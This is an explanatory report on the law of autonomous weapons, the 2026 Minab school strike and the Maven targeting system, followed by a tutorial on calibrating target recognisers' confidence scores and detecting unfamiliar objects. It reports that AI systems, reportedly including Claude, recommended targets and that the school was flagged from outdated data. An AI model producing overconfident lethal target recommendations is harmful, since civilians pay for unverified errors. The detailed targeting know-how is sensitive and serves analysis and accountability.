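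Sari also finds nothing in the treaty that reserves verification for people. The rule applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but it doesn't specify what instruments they may use. Some lawyers reply that only a human mind can doubt, so the rules on doubt assume that a person makes the judgement. Sari answers that a system does what those rules require if it holds fire whenever its confidence in a match falls below a set level. Whether that level is acceptable is then a question about the quality of the system.

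The ICRC could answer the objection about timing. Suppose a commander has good evidence that the only vessels in a stretch of sea are enemy warships. He can judge in advance that any ship the weapon finds there will be a lawful target, even though he can't say which one it will find. The weapon determines which ship that is, but the legality of the attack doesn't depend on the answer. The restrictions the ICRC proposes are meant to create such situations. Sari would still say that nobody has verified the individual ship, but the treaty requires only what is feasible, and the commander may have done everything feasible.

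Sari's answer about doubt also has a weakness, because the score measures confidence in a match with a profile, whereas Articles 50 and 52 concern doubt about whether a person or object is civilian. A weapon may identify a man with a rifle at 99% confidence and have no information on whether he is trying to surrender. A rule to hold fire below 99% would not protect him. For an enemy warship, a threshold can address both kinds of doubt, because recognising the class of object nearly settles its status. But a lorry, a house or a person can be recognised correctly while their status remains in doubt, and a threshold does not address that doubt.

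For other targets, the disagreement has less practical effect than its terms suggest. Both positions allow a radar-hunting weapon in an area without civilians. Sari thinks the law requires human involvement, other things being equal, when people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine. He would allow full delegation where involving people would delay the attack so much that it no longer served its purpose, provided the machine can verify targets well enough. No one has shown that a machine can do this for objects that are military by use. The ICRC's proposed restriction is therefore sensible for now, even if Sari is right that the treaty contains no absolute ban on delegation.

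States have not agreed on what role a person must play in legal assessments. A draft text from their negotiations in June 2026 calls for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari notes that the phrase could mean that a person must make every legal assessment, or only that a person must be accountable for it.

### The Minab school strike

The debate over autonomous weapons assumes that the operator starts with sound information about what may be attacked. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood next to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that independent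 investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports the findings that a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council published in September. The mission concluded that Tomahawk missiles had hit a "clearly identifiable" school and that its building was "the intended point of impact". It thereby ruled out both a stray missile and incidental damage from an attack on the compound next door. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike the same day on the city of Lamerd. The mission based its findings, which are not binding, on 73 interviews, satellite images, photographs and video. The American government did not answer its requests for information.

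"Intended" here describes where the missile was aimed, not whether the people who chose the target knew it was a school. The crime the mission named is indiscriminate attack, not a deliberate attack on civilians. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) summarised the investigators' view that American forces had acted recklessly.

The Pentagon has said very little in public. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. By 11 March, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), newspapers were reporting that a military inquiry had provisionally found the United States responsible. Investigators submitted their findings in April to Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, and an official quoted by Egypt Independent blamed the later delay on failures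 that went back years. Shalev reports that in May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The administration had not directly accepted responsibility when the UN mission reported.

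### What the Maven system did

Much of the argument about Minab concerns the Maven Smart System, a program that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on the system in the Iran campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

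According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unpublished inquiry. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, says they blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, although his newsletter's headline names only AI.

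Other sources blame people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relied on unnamed sources, and the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The official record that might confirm his opinion is still secret. Both software and people could have played a part, since a program can recommend a site from an old file and an officer can approve it.

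Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account establishes whether Claude had any part in selecting the school.

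Maven is a decision-support tool and does not fire weapons. The ICRC's paper expressly excludes such tools, so the limits it proposes for autonomous weapons would not have applied at Minab.

### Which part of the identification failed

There is little public evidence that software mistook one kind of building for another in the Minab strike. Maven does misidentify objects. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites 2024 Pentagon figures showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. But those figures measure how well the system identifies what is in an image, and the reports on Minab point to a site that the military had wrongly recorded.

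Sources in the account carried by Egypt Independent said officials believed the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval base. An enemy naval base is a lawful target, so the legal characterisation followed correctly from a false description. The last of Sari's four parts, linking the judgement to a particular object, apparently also worked, if the UN mission is right that the missile hit the building it was aimed at. The process failed in gathering information and judging its reliability.

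Several people seem to have had a chance to catch the error. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but the analyst's note did not reach the people who needed it because the data systems were not connected. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), those warnings were built into the platform staff used to develop targets.

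Semafor's account is more lenient towards the reviewers. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare old and new images would have had little reason to doubt the target. This is hard to reconcile with CNN's account, because an alert about old data is a reason for doubt. The unpublished inquiry may show whether the alerts covered this site and who saw them.

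On either account, an honest belief that the building was part of a base would not settle the legal question. Sari notes that the first feasible precaution listed in the American law of war manual is to review the accuracy and reliability of the supporting information. Human Rights Watch argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and that the attack could not be "boiled down to a blameless mistake". The strike was apparently planned against a fixed site, so it is hard to argue that there was no time to obtain a recent picture.

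It is not publicly known whether Maven gave the site a score, but a higher threshold cannot correct for out-of-date pictures. Suppose that a force holds files on 100 compounds, all of which were military bases when a satellite last photographed them, and that five have since become schools or clinics. A recogniser working from the old pictures might give every compound a score of 0.97. The force would then attack all 100 with a threshold of 0.95 and none with a threshold of 0.99. No threshold separates the five from the others, because the pictures were taken before the five changed use.

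A threshold could have caught the error only if the score fell as the evidence aged, or if the system had compared the file with a new image. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Software that compares old and new images might well detect a new wall or entrance. A school that moved into an unaltered barracks would be much harder to identify from above, and staff would need another source to learn who was inside.

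## What a confidence score means and how calibration is measured

Suppose a weapon attacks any vehicle that scores at least 0.95 as a missile launcher. If 95 of every 100 such vehicles are launchers, a commander can treat the score as a probability. If only 28 are, a commander who treats it that way is badly misled. The same software can produce either result, depending on how its developers trained and tested it and where the force uses it.

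### How a network produces a score

Most modern recognisers are neural networks. The last layer computes one number, called a logit, for each class on the network's list. Logits can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. A function called softmax turns them into scores by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, and then dividing each result by the total so that the scores add up to 1.

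| Class | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Score | Score if every logit doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Lorry | 2.3 | 10.0 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Armoured personnel carrier | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.05 | under 0.01 |

Doubling every logit doesn't change the order of the classes, so the recogniser still classifies this vehicle as a tank. Across a whole test it would make the same mistakes as before, but with higher confidence scores. Two recognisers can therefore be equally accurate and produce very different scores.

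Training tends to raise the scores. It adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the score given to the correct class. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, making its logits larger can still reduce the penalty. Its scores on those images therefore approach 1, and new images may then receive similar scores even when the network misclassifies them. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives memorised training data as the usual explanation for overconfidence, but adds that some simple classifiers are overconfident even with few parameters and plenty of data.

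Softmax scores satisfy the basic axioms of probability, but *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) points out that this does not guarantee they match how often the network is right. In that paper's example, a network that judged whether an image contained a vehicle gave scores too close to 0 and 1. Softmax scores also add up to 1 across the listed classes even when the image shows none of them, so a combine harvester would still receive scores for tank, lorry and personnel carrier.

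*Definitions and Performance Measures* notes that engineers use the word "confidence" colloquially for a score such as the 0.80 in "launcher, 0.80". A statistician would use it for a statement about a range, such as an 80% probability that the true value lies between 0.7 and 0.9. A target report with only a label and a score gives no range, so the reader can't tell whether the 0.80 is based on thousands of similar test images or on five.

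### Two questions in one score

An object detector's score may combine the estimated probability that a box contains any object with the probability that the object belongs to a particular class. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), a paper on helping aircraft find runways, describes a detector that multiplies the first probability, called "objectness", by the second.

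Suppose a detector gives one box an objectness of 0.95 and a launcher probability of 0.80, and gives another box 0.80 and 0.95. It multiplies the two numbers, so both boxes score 0.76. The first box almost certainly contains a vehicle, but there is a one-in-five chance that the vehicle isn't a launcher and is perhaps a lorry with people in it. The main doubt about the second box is whether it contains anything but a warm patch of ground. An attacker who sees only the score can't tell whether the main risk is harming civilians or wasting a missile.

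Some scores also cover the position of the box. *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input* (Karlson, Ban et al., 2024) describes the score as meant to express confidence both that the object is a relevant target and that it lies within the predicted box. Testers usually count a detection as correct only if the predicted box sufficiently overlaps the true one. They measure overlap by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and often require at least 0.5.

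The overlap test works badly for small objects. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied a detector that finds people in infrared images taken by drones at heights of 60 to 130 metres. Some people occupied a box only 4 pixels wide and 12 high. If the predicted box is two pixels too far to one side and one pixel too high, the overlap falls to 0.30 and the detection counts as wrong, even though the box is visibly on the person. The same detection scores 0.87 on an alternative measure based on the distance between the boxes. Among detections that failed the overlap test and had no other person nearby, 83.8% passed the distance test. Whether this detector's confidence scores seem too high or too low therefore depends partly on which test is used to count a detection as correct.

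Zhang and Su also cut people out of images where they barely stood out and pasted them onto backgrounds from images where people stood out clearly. This raised the scores by about 0.15 compared with pasting onto a similar background. The opposite swap lowered them by about 0.11. Both comparisons used fewer than 50 people, but the pixels showing each person stayed the same, so the background alone changed the scores.

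### A formal definition of calibration

A recogniser is calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1:

P(the label is correct | the score is p) = p

The vertical bar means "given that", so scores must match outcomes at every point on the scale. This version considers only the highest-scoring class for each object, and Lane describes it as the most common. A stricter version, called class-wise calibration, applies the test to each class separately:

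P(the object is a launcher | its launcher score is p) = p

The strictest version of calibration requires the scores for all classes to be right, not just the top one, which matters when the less likely classes differ in their consequences. A vehicle that scores 0.90 as a launcher might score the other 0.10 as a fuel tanker for the same missile unit or as an ambulance. The top score is the same in both cases, but only in the second does the attacker have reason to worry about hitting an ambulance.

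Positive identification (PID) concerns a single object, but calibration is measured across a group. A score of 0.95 means at most that the recogniser is right about 95% of vehicles with that score, and those vehicles may be in different settings. Suppose five-sixths of the vehicles that score 0.95 as launchers are in the open, where 99% of them are launchers, and the rest are beside trees, where only 75% are. Overall, 95% are launchers, so the recogniser passes the calibration test at that score. But a commander looking at a vehicle beside trees faces a one-in-four chance of error. To give that commander a useful number, testers would have to check calibration separately for vehicles beside trees.

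### Measuring calibration with score bins

Few objects receive exactly the same score, so testers group similar scores into bins. The table shows an invented test in which a recogniser gave each of 1,000 vehicles a launcher score. Of these vehicles, 53 were launchers.

| Launcher score | Vehicles | Mean score | Launchers | Actual share | Gap | Gap × share of all vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
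| 0.0–0.2 | 900 | 0.02 | 9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 40 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 20 | 0.95 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.006 |

A reliability diagram plots the mean score in each bin on the horizontal axis and the share of identifications that were correct on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated recogniser produces points on the diagonal. All five points in this test fall below it, which means the recogniser is overconfident.

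The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of objects in each bin. Here it is the sum of the last column, 0.020, or two percentage points. The average is low even though seven of the 20 vehicles in the top bin were not launchers, because 900 vehicles that nobody would have attacked were easy to dismiss. The problem is visible in the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.30. Lane suggests that this measure may suit safety-critical uses best, but warns that it depends heavily on where testers draw the bins and can mislead when a bin contains few objects. With only 20 vehicles in the top bin, the actual share of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.11.

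Some testers use bins that each contain the same number of objects instead of covering the same range of scores. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) favors this method as more resilient. In this test, however, it would make the problem harder to see. With five bins of 200 vehicles each, the 20 highest-scoring vehicles would share a bin with 180 others, most of which scored below 0.2.

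The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a launcher and 0 for anything else. It doesn't need bins. A confidence score of 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the total if the vehicle is a launcher and 0.9025, or 361 times as much, if it is not. If every vehicle in the table had the mean confidence score of its bin, the Brier score would be about 0.033.

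The two measures can rank recognisers differently. A recogniser that gave every vehicle a score of 0.053, the share of launchers in the test, would have a perfect ECE of zero but would be useless, because it would not distinguish between vehicles. Its Brier score would be about 0.050, worse than 0.033. The Brier score depends on both how well a recogniser separates launchers from lorries and how well calibrated its scores are, so a poor result does not show which of these is at fault.

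An average can also hide one badly calibrated class. Suppose a recogniser labels 1,000 vehicles, each with a score of 0.98. It labels 950 as lorries, and 931 of those labels (98%) are correct. It labels the other 50 as launchers, and 40 of those (80%) are correct. Overall, 971 labels are correct, so the ECE is only 0.009, but for the launcher label the gap between score and accuracy is 0.18. A force that attacks launchers needs to know how often high-scoring launcher labels are correct, and the ordinary ECE may reveal very little about this.

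Detectors need further checks, such as the method in *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026), which groups detections by the position and size of the box as well as by score. For a target detector, this could show that the scores are reliable for large, nearby vehicles but not for small, distant ones. Testers must also decide whether to give each image or each detection equal weight. Zhang and Su weight images equally because an operator inspects whole images, so an image with 20 boxes should not count 20 times as much as an image with one. That reasoning wouldn't suit a weapon that might attack the object in any of the 20 boxes.

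### Temperature scaling

Engineers can often improve poor scores without retraining the recogniser. A simple and common method is temperature scaling:

1. They train the recogniser and then leave it unchanged.
2. They run it on labelled images that they kept out of training and record the logits.
3. They divide every logit by the same positive number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. If zₖ is the logit for class k, its new score is exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T), where the sum covers all the classes.
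4. They search for the value of T that gives the smallest average penalty, using the same negative logarithm as in training.
5. They apply that value of T to every new image.

A temperature above 1 lowers the top score. With T = 2, the logits for the tank, lorry and personnel carrier become 2.0, 1.15 and 0.6, and the score for tank falls from 0.80 to 0.60. With T = 0.5, it rises from 0.80 to 0.96. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes, so it can't correct a wrong label. It also applies the same temperature to every class, so it can't lower inflated launcher scores without also changing accurate lorry scores.

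The method depends on correct labels for the images in the second step, but the analysts who label military test images may disagree. Suppose three of five analysts call a blurred shape a launcher, and the test data label it as one. Engineers who fit scores to such labels will push the scores for similar images towards 1, although two of the five analysts saw something else. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) found that standard methods fitted to voted labels failed to close this gap between the scores and the analysts' level of agreement. The most flexible method did consistently worse than temperature scaling because its extra flexibility helped it fit the voted labels more closely.

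### What studies of recognisers have found

In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues reported that the image networks of the time were systematically overconfident and that temperature scaling was an effective fix. Many later papers repeat that result as a general fact about neural networks. However, *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that three newer designs trained on very large image collections were underconfident on ordinary photographs like those in their training data, meaning they were right more often than their scores indicated. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016.

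The pattern changed when Hekler and colleagues adapted networks to four sets of medical images. The designs ranked differently, and on the set where they tested image corruption, calibration error again rose with classification error, as it had in older networks. They attribute the newer networks' good results on corrupted photographs to extensive training on similar images, which specialised fields lack. Temperature scaling could also make scores worse when the images were severely altered. Radar and infrared recognition of military vehicles resembles medical imaging more than ordinary photography, since developers usually have few images and few classes. Findings from ordinary photographs are therefore weak evidence about a weapon's confidence scores.

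In *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Kim (2025) tested three networks on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of military vehicles. The test images were taken from steeper downward angles than the training images.

| Network | Accuracy in test | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Largest gap in any bin, before scaling |
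|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 97.9% | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.66 |
| AConvNet | 76.4% | 0.183 | 0.169 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-18 | 92.8% | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.31 |

ConvNet's confidence differed from its accuracy by about one percentage point on average, but by 66 points in its worst bin. Lee and Kim regard the largest gap as an unstable measure, and because ConvNet is right 98% of the time, that bin probably held few images. A force using the network would still want to know which vehicles those images showed.

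Temperature scaling doubled ConvNet's ECE. The network had correctly classified every image in the set used to choose T, so higher scores always reduced the penalty, and the search produced a temperature of about 0.03, which multiplies every logit by more than 30. The resulting ECE of 0.021 equals the network's error rate in the test, as expected if almost every score had moved to about 1. Raising the threshold would then remove few of the mistakes, because they would have the same scores as the correct answers.

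Developers may get little warning that a network will perform poorly on new images. AConvNet, for example, classified 98.6% of its validation images correctly but only 76.4% of its test images. One training pass earlier, its test accuracy had been 93.3%. Developers without the test labels would have seen only the near-perfect validation accuracy and similarly high confidence scores. Lee and Kim's calibration method reduced the network's ECE to 0.085 at best, which still leaves an average gap of more than eight percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

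*Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) compared programs that combine optical and radar images to map land cover. Existing methods tended to be overconfident in cloudy areas, while the paper's own method stayed close to calibrated. Mapping land cover is a different task from finding launchers, but the result shows why one calibration figure for a whole data set can be misleading. Zhou and colleagues name four criteria for evaluating a radar ATR system: accuracy, adaptability, robustness and efficiency. A system could do well on all four without its developer ever checking whether identifications scored at 0.9 are correct 90% of the time.

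Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can also state their confidence when asked. *Spatial-Semantic Uncertainty in VLM-Based Target Search* (2026) tried six ways of getting a confidence score from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for 500 target images. Accuracy stayed between 89% and 93%, but the quality of the scores varied much more. The method with the lowest ECE, 0.047, did not produce the fewest confident mistakes. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) tested models available by May 2025 and found systematic overconfidence. For two of the three types of model it compared, most models had an ECE above 0.25 in most settings. Newer models may do better, but a developer who rewords the question would need to measure calibration again.

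### How the base rate changes the meaning of a flag

Even a recogniser with excellent test results can be wrong about most of the vehicles it flags if real targets are rare. The table uses the rates from the earlier example, in which the recogniser flags 95% of launchers and 1% of civilian vehicles, and varies only the number of launchers.

| Launchers among 1,000 vehicles | Launchers flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flagged vehicles that are launchers |
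|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 8 | 96% |
| 20 | 19 | about 10 | 66% |
| 2 | about 2 | about 10 | 16% |

The recogniser's error rate for each type of vehicle is the same in every row. When launchers are rare, there are far more civilian vehicles for it to misidentify. A commander might reasonably treat a flag as strong evidence in the first row, but in the last row five out of six flagged vehicles are civilian.

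A force can move down this table as it destroys targets. If it destroys 15 of the 20 launchers, five of the remaining 985 vehicles will be launchers, and only about a third of new flags will be correct. The software will look the same to its operators, who may trust it more because of its earlier successes.

### Correcting a score for a new base rate

Calibration holds only for the mix of objects in the test. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, ATR scores often rest on the assumption that all classes are equally common. With three classes, each would have a prior probability (its probability before anyone looks at the image) of one-third. This assumption is convenient in a laboratory, but the classes are unlikely to be equally common on a road.

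Suppose testers calibrate a recogniser on images of which half show launchers and half show civilian vehicles. A vehicle then scores 0.95 as a launcher in a place where launchers make up 2% of vehicles. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the corrected figure. It is simplest to use odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

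odds after seeing the image = odds before seeing it × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often launchers produce such an image than civilian vehicles do. A score of 0.95 means odds of 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. In the test, the odds before seeing the image were 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is also 19.

On the road, the odds before seeing the image are 0.02 to 0.98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 19 gives odds of 19 to 49. The probability that the vehicle is a launcher is therefore 19 / (19 + 49), or about 0.28.

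The general formula, for a test score p, a share of launchers π in the test and a share π′ in the place of use, is:

corrected score = p(π′/π) / [p(π′/π) + (1 − p)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)]

With more than two classes, engineers multiply each class's score by the class's new share divided by its old share, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

The correction magnifies small errors in test scores near 1. Where launchers are 2% of vehicles, a test score of 0.99 becomes 0.67, while a score of 0.999 becomes 0.95. The test scores differ by less than one percentage point, which would barely affect the ECE. If the recogniser gives 0.999 to vehicles that should get 0.99, the commander will expect one attack in 20 to be a mistake, when the actual rate is one in three.

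All this assumes that each class looks the same in the test and in use, and that only the proportions differ. Launchers and civilian vehicles must each score 0.95 as often on the road as they did in the test. The assumption fails if the enemy covers its launchers with netting, or if the test used family cars while the road is full of lorries carrying pipes. If the recogniser flags 3% of those lorries instead of 1%, the share of correct flags in the 20-launcher example falls from 66% to 39%, and adjusting for the number of launchers would not reveal the change.

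The other difficulty is that nobody knows the base rate in a war exactly. *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out that a force will have some intelligence about the enemy, and recommends that testers report the priors they assumed. But the corrected score depends heavily on the estimated base rate. A score of 0.95 on the balanced test becomes 0.16 if launchers are 1% of vehicles, 0.50 if they are 5% and 0.68 if they are 10%. Intelligence staff could easily disagree by that much about a single district. Their estimate also depends on which vehicles they count, since launchers may be 1% of all traffic in a province but 10% of the heavy vehicles on one forest track at night.

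Somebody therefore has to enter a military estimate of the base rate into the software or accept the developers' default. An officer who doesn't know which estimate the software uses may count the same evidence twice. If engineers have raised the base rate because of a report that launchers are using a certain road, the score already reflects that report. An officer who then cites the report as independent confirmation of the score will be more certain than the evidence allows.

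## Objects and conditions the system was not trained on

Correcting a score for the base rate works only if the vehicles in the area look like those in the test, and in a war some will not. A farmer may own a machine that nobody photographed for the training set, or snow may cover a tank that the training set shows only in summer. Engineers call an image out-of-distribution when the object or the viewing conditions differ from those in the training data, and a recogniser may still give such an image a high score.

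### Why an unfamiliar object can score highly

Training adjusts a recogniser to separate the classes on its list from one another. The usual training penalty does not account for objects outside the list, but softmax still gives such an object scores for the listed classes that add up to 1.

Suppose a recogniser has two classes, launcher and lorry, and separates them mainly by how strongly long tubes reflect radar. The launcher score then depends only on d, the launcher logit minus the lorry logit:

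launcher score = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

In training, launchers had values of d around 3, which gives a score of 0.95, and lorries had values around −3, which gives 0.05. Suppose a lorry carrying steel pipes then drives past. The training data contained nothing like it, and the pipes reflect radar more strongly than any launch tube, so d is 6 and the launcher score is 0.998. The lorry scores higher than real launchers because it is further from the boundary between the two classes.

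Other unfamiliar objects fall near the boundary and receive middling scores. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes a once-common technique that set a threshold on the assumption that unknown objects would receive low probabilities. The survey's objections are that the range of possible unknown objects is very large, and that some images, including deliberately misleading ones, receive high scores anyway.

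### New objects and new conditions

A recogniser whose list contains only tanks and lorries should reject a combine harvester as unknown. Ideally, it would still recognise a known object in new conditions, such as a tank in snow, with a damaged turret or seen from an unusual angle. Some researchers therefore argue that only new classes matter in practice, because a good recogniser ought to cope with new conditions. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, suggests that such recognisers do not yet exist.

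Radar recognisers are especially sensitive to the angle of view. Zhou and colleagues explain that even a small change in angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly.

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described an experimental targeting program that failed when conditions changed. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program first received data from a sensor searching at an angle for one surface-to-surface missile, then from another sensor searching for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate about 25% of the time but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He attributed the failure to the training data rather than the algorithm.

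The account rests on Simpson's remarks alone. The article doesn't report how many images the test used, what counted as a success or how confident the program was before the change, so the program's confidence may have fallen somewhat. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is impossible to tell which change lowered the accuracy. Air Force Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", but the original article describes a test. If Simpson's figures are right, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 65 percentage points, so a threshold of 0.9 would have offered little protection.

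An overall accuracy figure can also hide a failure of this kind. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) trained recognisers on one satellite's radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels, then tested them on sharper images from another satellite. One recogniser was right 64% of the time. It classified almost every cargo ship correctly but got every tanker and fishing vessel wrong. In effect, it labelled everything a cargo ship, and 64% of the test ships were cargo ships.

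### Civilian look-alikes, decoys and camouflage

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, sorts out-of-distribution images by their distance from the training data. Far ones are very easy to detect, but near ones are difficult because they resemble the known classes. The pipe lorry is a near case because it resembles a launcher, and mistaking it for one could kill the driver. If the developers had included pipe lorries in the training data, this would be an ordinary classification error that testers could count. When they leave such lorries out of both training and testing, the test results can't show whether the system makes this mistake.

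*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) describes an even harder "adjacent" case, in which known and unknown images share most of their features, such as the same face with different expressions. A military equivalent might be two lorries of the same model under identical tarpaulins, one carrying launch tubes and the other drainage pipes.

An enemy can also mislead the system on purpose. Camouflage makes a target look like its surroundings or like something harmless, so it mostly causes missed targets. The director of a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones told Military Times that automatic targeting captured fewer than half of targets because they were camouflaged.

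A good decoy has the features a recogniser uses to identify a real target, so software that looks for unfamiliar objects is unlikely to flag it. Hitting a decoy wastes a weapon and may harm anyone nearby. Disguising real targets can endanger civilians more directly. If an enemy hides launchers under lorry covers and developers retrain the recogniser to find them, it may also give ordinary covered lorries higher scores as launchers.

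### How software searches for unfamiliar images

A novelty detector is software that tries to recognise out-of-distribution images. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out the general rule in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*. The detector computes a score that should be high for familiar images and low for unfamiliar ones. The system releases the recogniser's label if the score is above a threshold and withholds it if the score is below. Detection methods differ in how they compute the score.

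The **maximum softmax score** check sets S to the highest class score, which the recogniser has already computed. This check may add nothing for a weapon. If the weapon attacks only vehicles with a launcher score of at least 0.95, each of those vehicles also has a highest class score of at least 0.95, so a novelty threshold of 0.95 or lower would never reject one. The pipe lorry, with a score of 0.998, would pass.

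**Energy score.** Softmax discards the overall size of the logits and keeps only the differences between them. The energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps the size:

S = log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^zₖ)

The z's are the logits for the k classes, and the energy is −S. In the earlier example, the logits for tank, lorry and personnel carrier were 4.0, 2.3 and 1.2, so S is about 4.2. If an unfamiliar object produced logits of 1.0, −0.7 and −1.8, softmax would give the same scores as before, including 0.80 for tank, but S would fall to 1.2. The method works when unfamiliar objects produce smaller logits. It would miss the pipe lorry if the strong reflection raised the launcher logit.

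**Distance in feature space.** Just before it computes the logits, a network reduces the image to a list of numbers called features, often several hundred of them. Similar images tend to have similar features, so a detector can measure how far a new image lies from the training images. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

1. Engineers run the training images through the network and calculate the mean features μ of each class.
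2. They calculate a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together.
3. For a new image with features f, the detector computes √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)) for each class.
4. It takes the smallest of these distances. A large value means that the image is far from every class.

The matrix adjusts the distance for how much each feature normally varies. If one feature typically varies by 5 units and another by 1, a difference of 5 units is unremarkable in the first but large in the second. This method might well catch the pipe lorry. If d was between 2 and 4 for nearly all launchers in training, a value of 6 would stand out.

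A nearest-neighbour detector compares a new image with individual reference images instead of class means. Rainey and colleagues scaled every feature vector to the same length and measured the distance from each reference image to its k-th nearest neighbour. They set the threshold so that only 1% of these distances exceeded it. Their detector flags a new image if the distance to its k-th nearest reference image is above the threshold.

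**Open-set classifiers** sort objects into the classes they were trained on and reject objects that don't appear to belong to any of them. One, OpenMax, measures how far an image is from the mean of each class and uses a statistical model of extreme distances to test whether that distance is unusual. If it is, OpenMax reduces the class's score and moves the difference to an extra class called "unknown".

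Developers can also train the recogniser on images that belong to none of its classes, a technique called outlier exposure. With seven classes, for example, they train it to give each class a score of one-seventh for each of these images. The results depend on which images they choose, since a recogniser trained this way on ships may still give one of its classes a high score when it receives an image of farm machinery.

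### How often novelty detectors fail

Researchers usually report two measures. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of familiar images accepted against the share of unfamiliar images accepted at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image has a higher S than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

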